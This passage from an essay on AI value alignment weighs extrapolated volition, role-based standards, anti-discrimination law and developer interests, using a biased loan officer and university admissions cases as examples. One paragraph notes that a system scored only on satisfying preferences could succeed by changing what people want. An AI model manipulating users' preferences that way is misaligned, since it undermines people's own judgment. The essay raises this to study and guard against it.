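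This is a serious problem for extrapolated volition, because knowing far more and thinking far faster are themselves unfamiliar conditions. A loan officer has views about income and savings, but he may have none about refusing a loan because an applicant's DNA predicts an illness in ten years. A machine that extrapolated from his old decisions would still produce an answer, but that answer might reflect the extrapolation method more than his values.

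Dai's argument rests on an analogy, and nobody knows how badly human values would fail. People's judgments do shift under much milder changes, such as being asked whether a dog breaks a rule instead of what it looks like. But people have faced new conditions before and revised their views through experience and argument, which suggests introducing changes slowly enough for them to do so again. Christiano's case for narrow value learning supports the same approach, since a machine that keeps people in control and helps them think lets them postpone the hardest questions.

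The machine's help could itself corrupt decision-makers' thinking. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a system judged only by how well it satisfies preferences could succeed by changing what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) would therefore have an AI assistant avoid carrying preferences from one context into another without good reason, and leave hard choices to the person. That would limit the damage, but a lender with the DNA results still has to approve or refuse the loan.

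### The job instead of the person

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a right version of a person's preferences exists. If someone's wishes have adapted to oppressive surroundings, the new wishes are no better informed than the old ones, and more information may not reverse the change. They propose that an AI serving a person in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. In their view, this already happens when people rate chatbots' answers for training, because the raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they would enjoy reading it.

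This gives a clear answer for the loan officer, whose job is to lend the company's money to people who are likely enough to repay it. Disliking group B and avoiding paperwork are not part of that job, so neither motive counts, whether the officer is ashamed or proud of the dislike. This proposal rules out the bigot's motive more easily than any other does, even if he has reflected on it carefully, because nobody hired him to decide which groups deserve credit.

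But somebody has to define the job, and its rules can require discrimination. In Texas in 1945, an admissions officer who followed the rules had to refuse Sweatt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate the standards, and that developers be able to justify them to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Applicants from B could reasonably reject a higher threshold for their group, but the bigot would also reject an equal one, so the method works only if we judge his objection unreasonable, which is a moral judgment. Kazeev and Phan worry that a negotiation among prejudiced people would endorse their prejudices.

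Where people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that those people would hypothetically agree to, which brings back some of the guesswork of extrapolated volition. Their approach still has the practical advantage that applicants, officers and regulators can argue about a rule such as "one threshold for everybody" without understanding a reward function inferred from thousands of decisions.

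### What the law settles

Sometimes the public has already decided, through law, whether a motive should count. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. If A and B are racial groups, a separate threshold of 0.90 is unlawful whether the officer is mistaken, ashamed or proud, so the lender does not need to know which.

The ban applies even if loans to B do cost an extra 0.125. The lender can still cover that cost with a single threshold of 0.85, which the officer applied when he could not see applicants' groups. The law requires both groups to share the cost, and we could not learn this from the officer's behaviour, however much data we had.

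However, a ban covers only the traits it names. It would prohibit the deduction for foreign names at St George's, but probably not the judges' reaction to badly groomed defendants. Laws can also be prejudiced, as the Texas rule was. Kazeev and Phan therefore define lawfulness mainly as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, and treat unjust laws as a separate problem. By that definition alone, a lender that applied a published 0.90 threshold to every applicant from B might seem lawful.

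People who agree on the wording of a law can still disagree about what it forbids. In 1970, the University of Washington's law school rejected a Jewish applicant named DeFunis, although it would have accepted a minority applicant with his grades. He argued that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids any use of race. Dworkin argued that it forbids only policies that fail to treat people as equals, and that the school's policy did treat them as equals. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding the question because DeFunis was going to graduate regardless of its ruling. In 2023, the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A machine built to follow admissions law would have had to change its answer after that ruling, and until then its designers would have had to choose an interpretation.

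### The interests of those who choose

The people who decide which motives count have motives of their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI developers who need investors and answer to governments are unlikely to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially. The researchers expect something closer to a "tyranny of creator values".

The British lender, for example, had good reason to remove the effect of its examiners' bonuses from a model, because the bonuses reduced its profit. It had no such reason to remove the effect of its own interest in customers who kept topping up loans at 600% a year, though the borrowers might have removed that first if they had chosen what to filter out.

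Kazeev and Phan face a similar charge, that their floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness reflects Western values. They reply that each item can be tested against something other than people's preferences, as accuracy can be tested against the facts, but they concede that choosing such tests is itself part of a tradition. They also propose that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities can challenge it. The value of such a challenge to applicants from group B would depend on whether anyone could make the lender respond.
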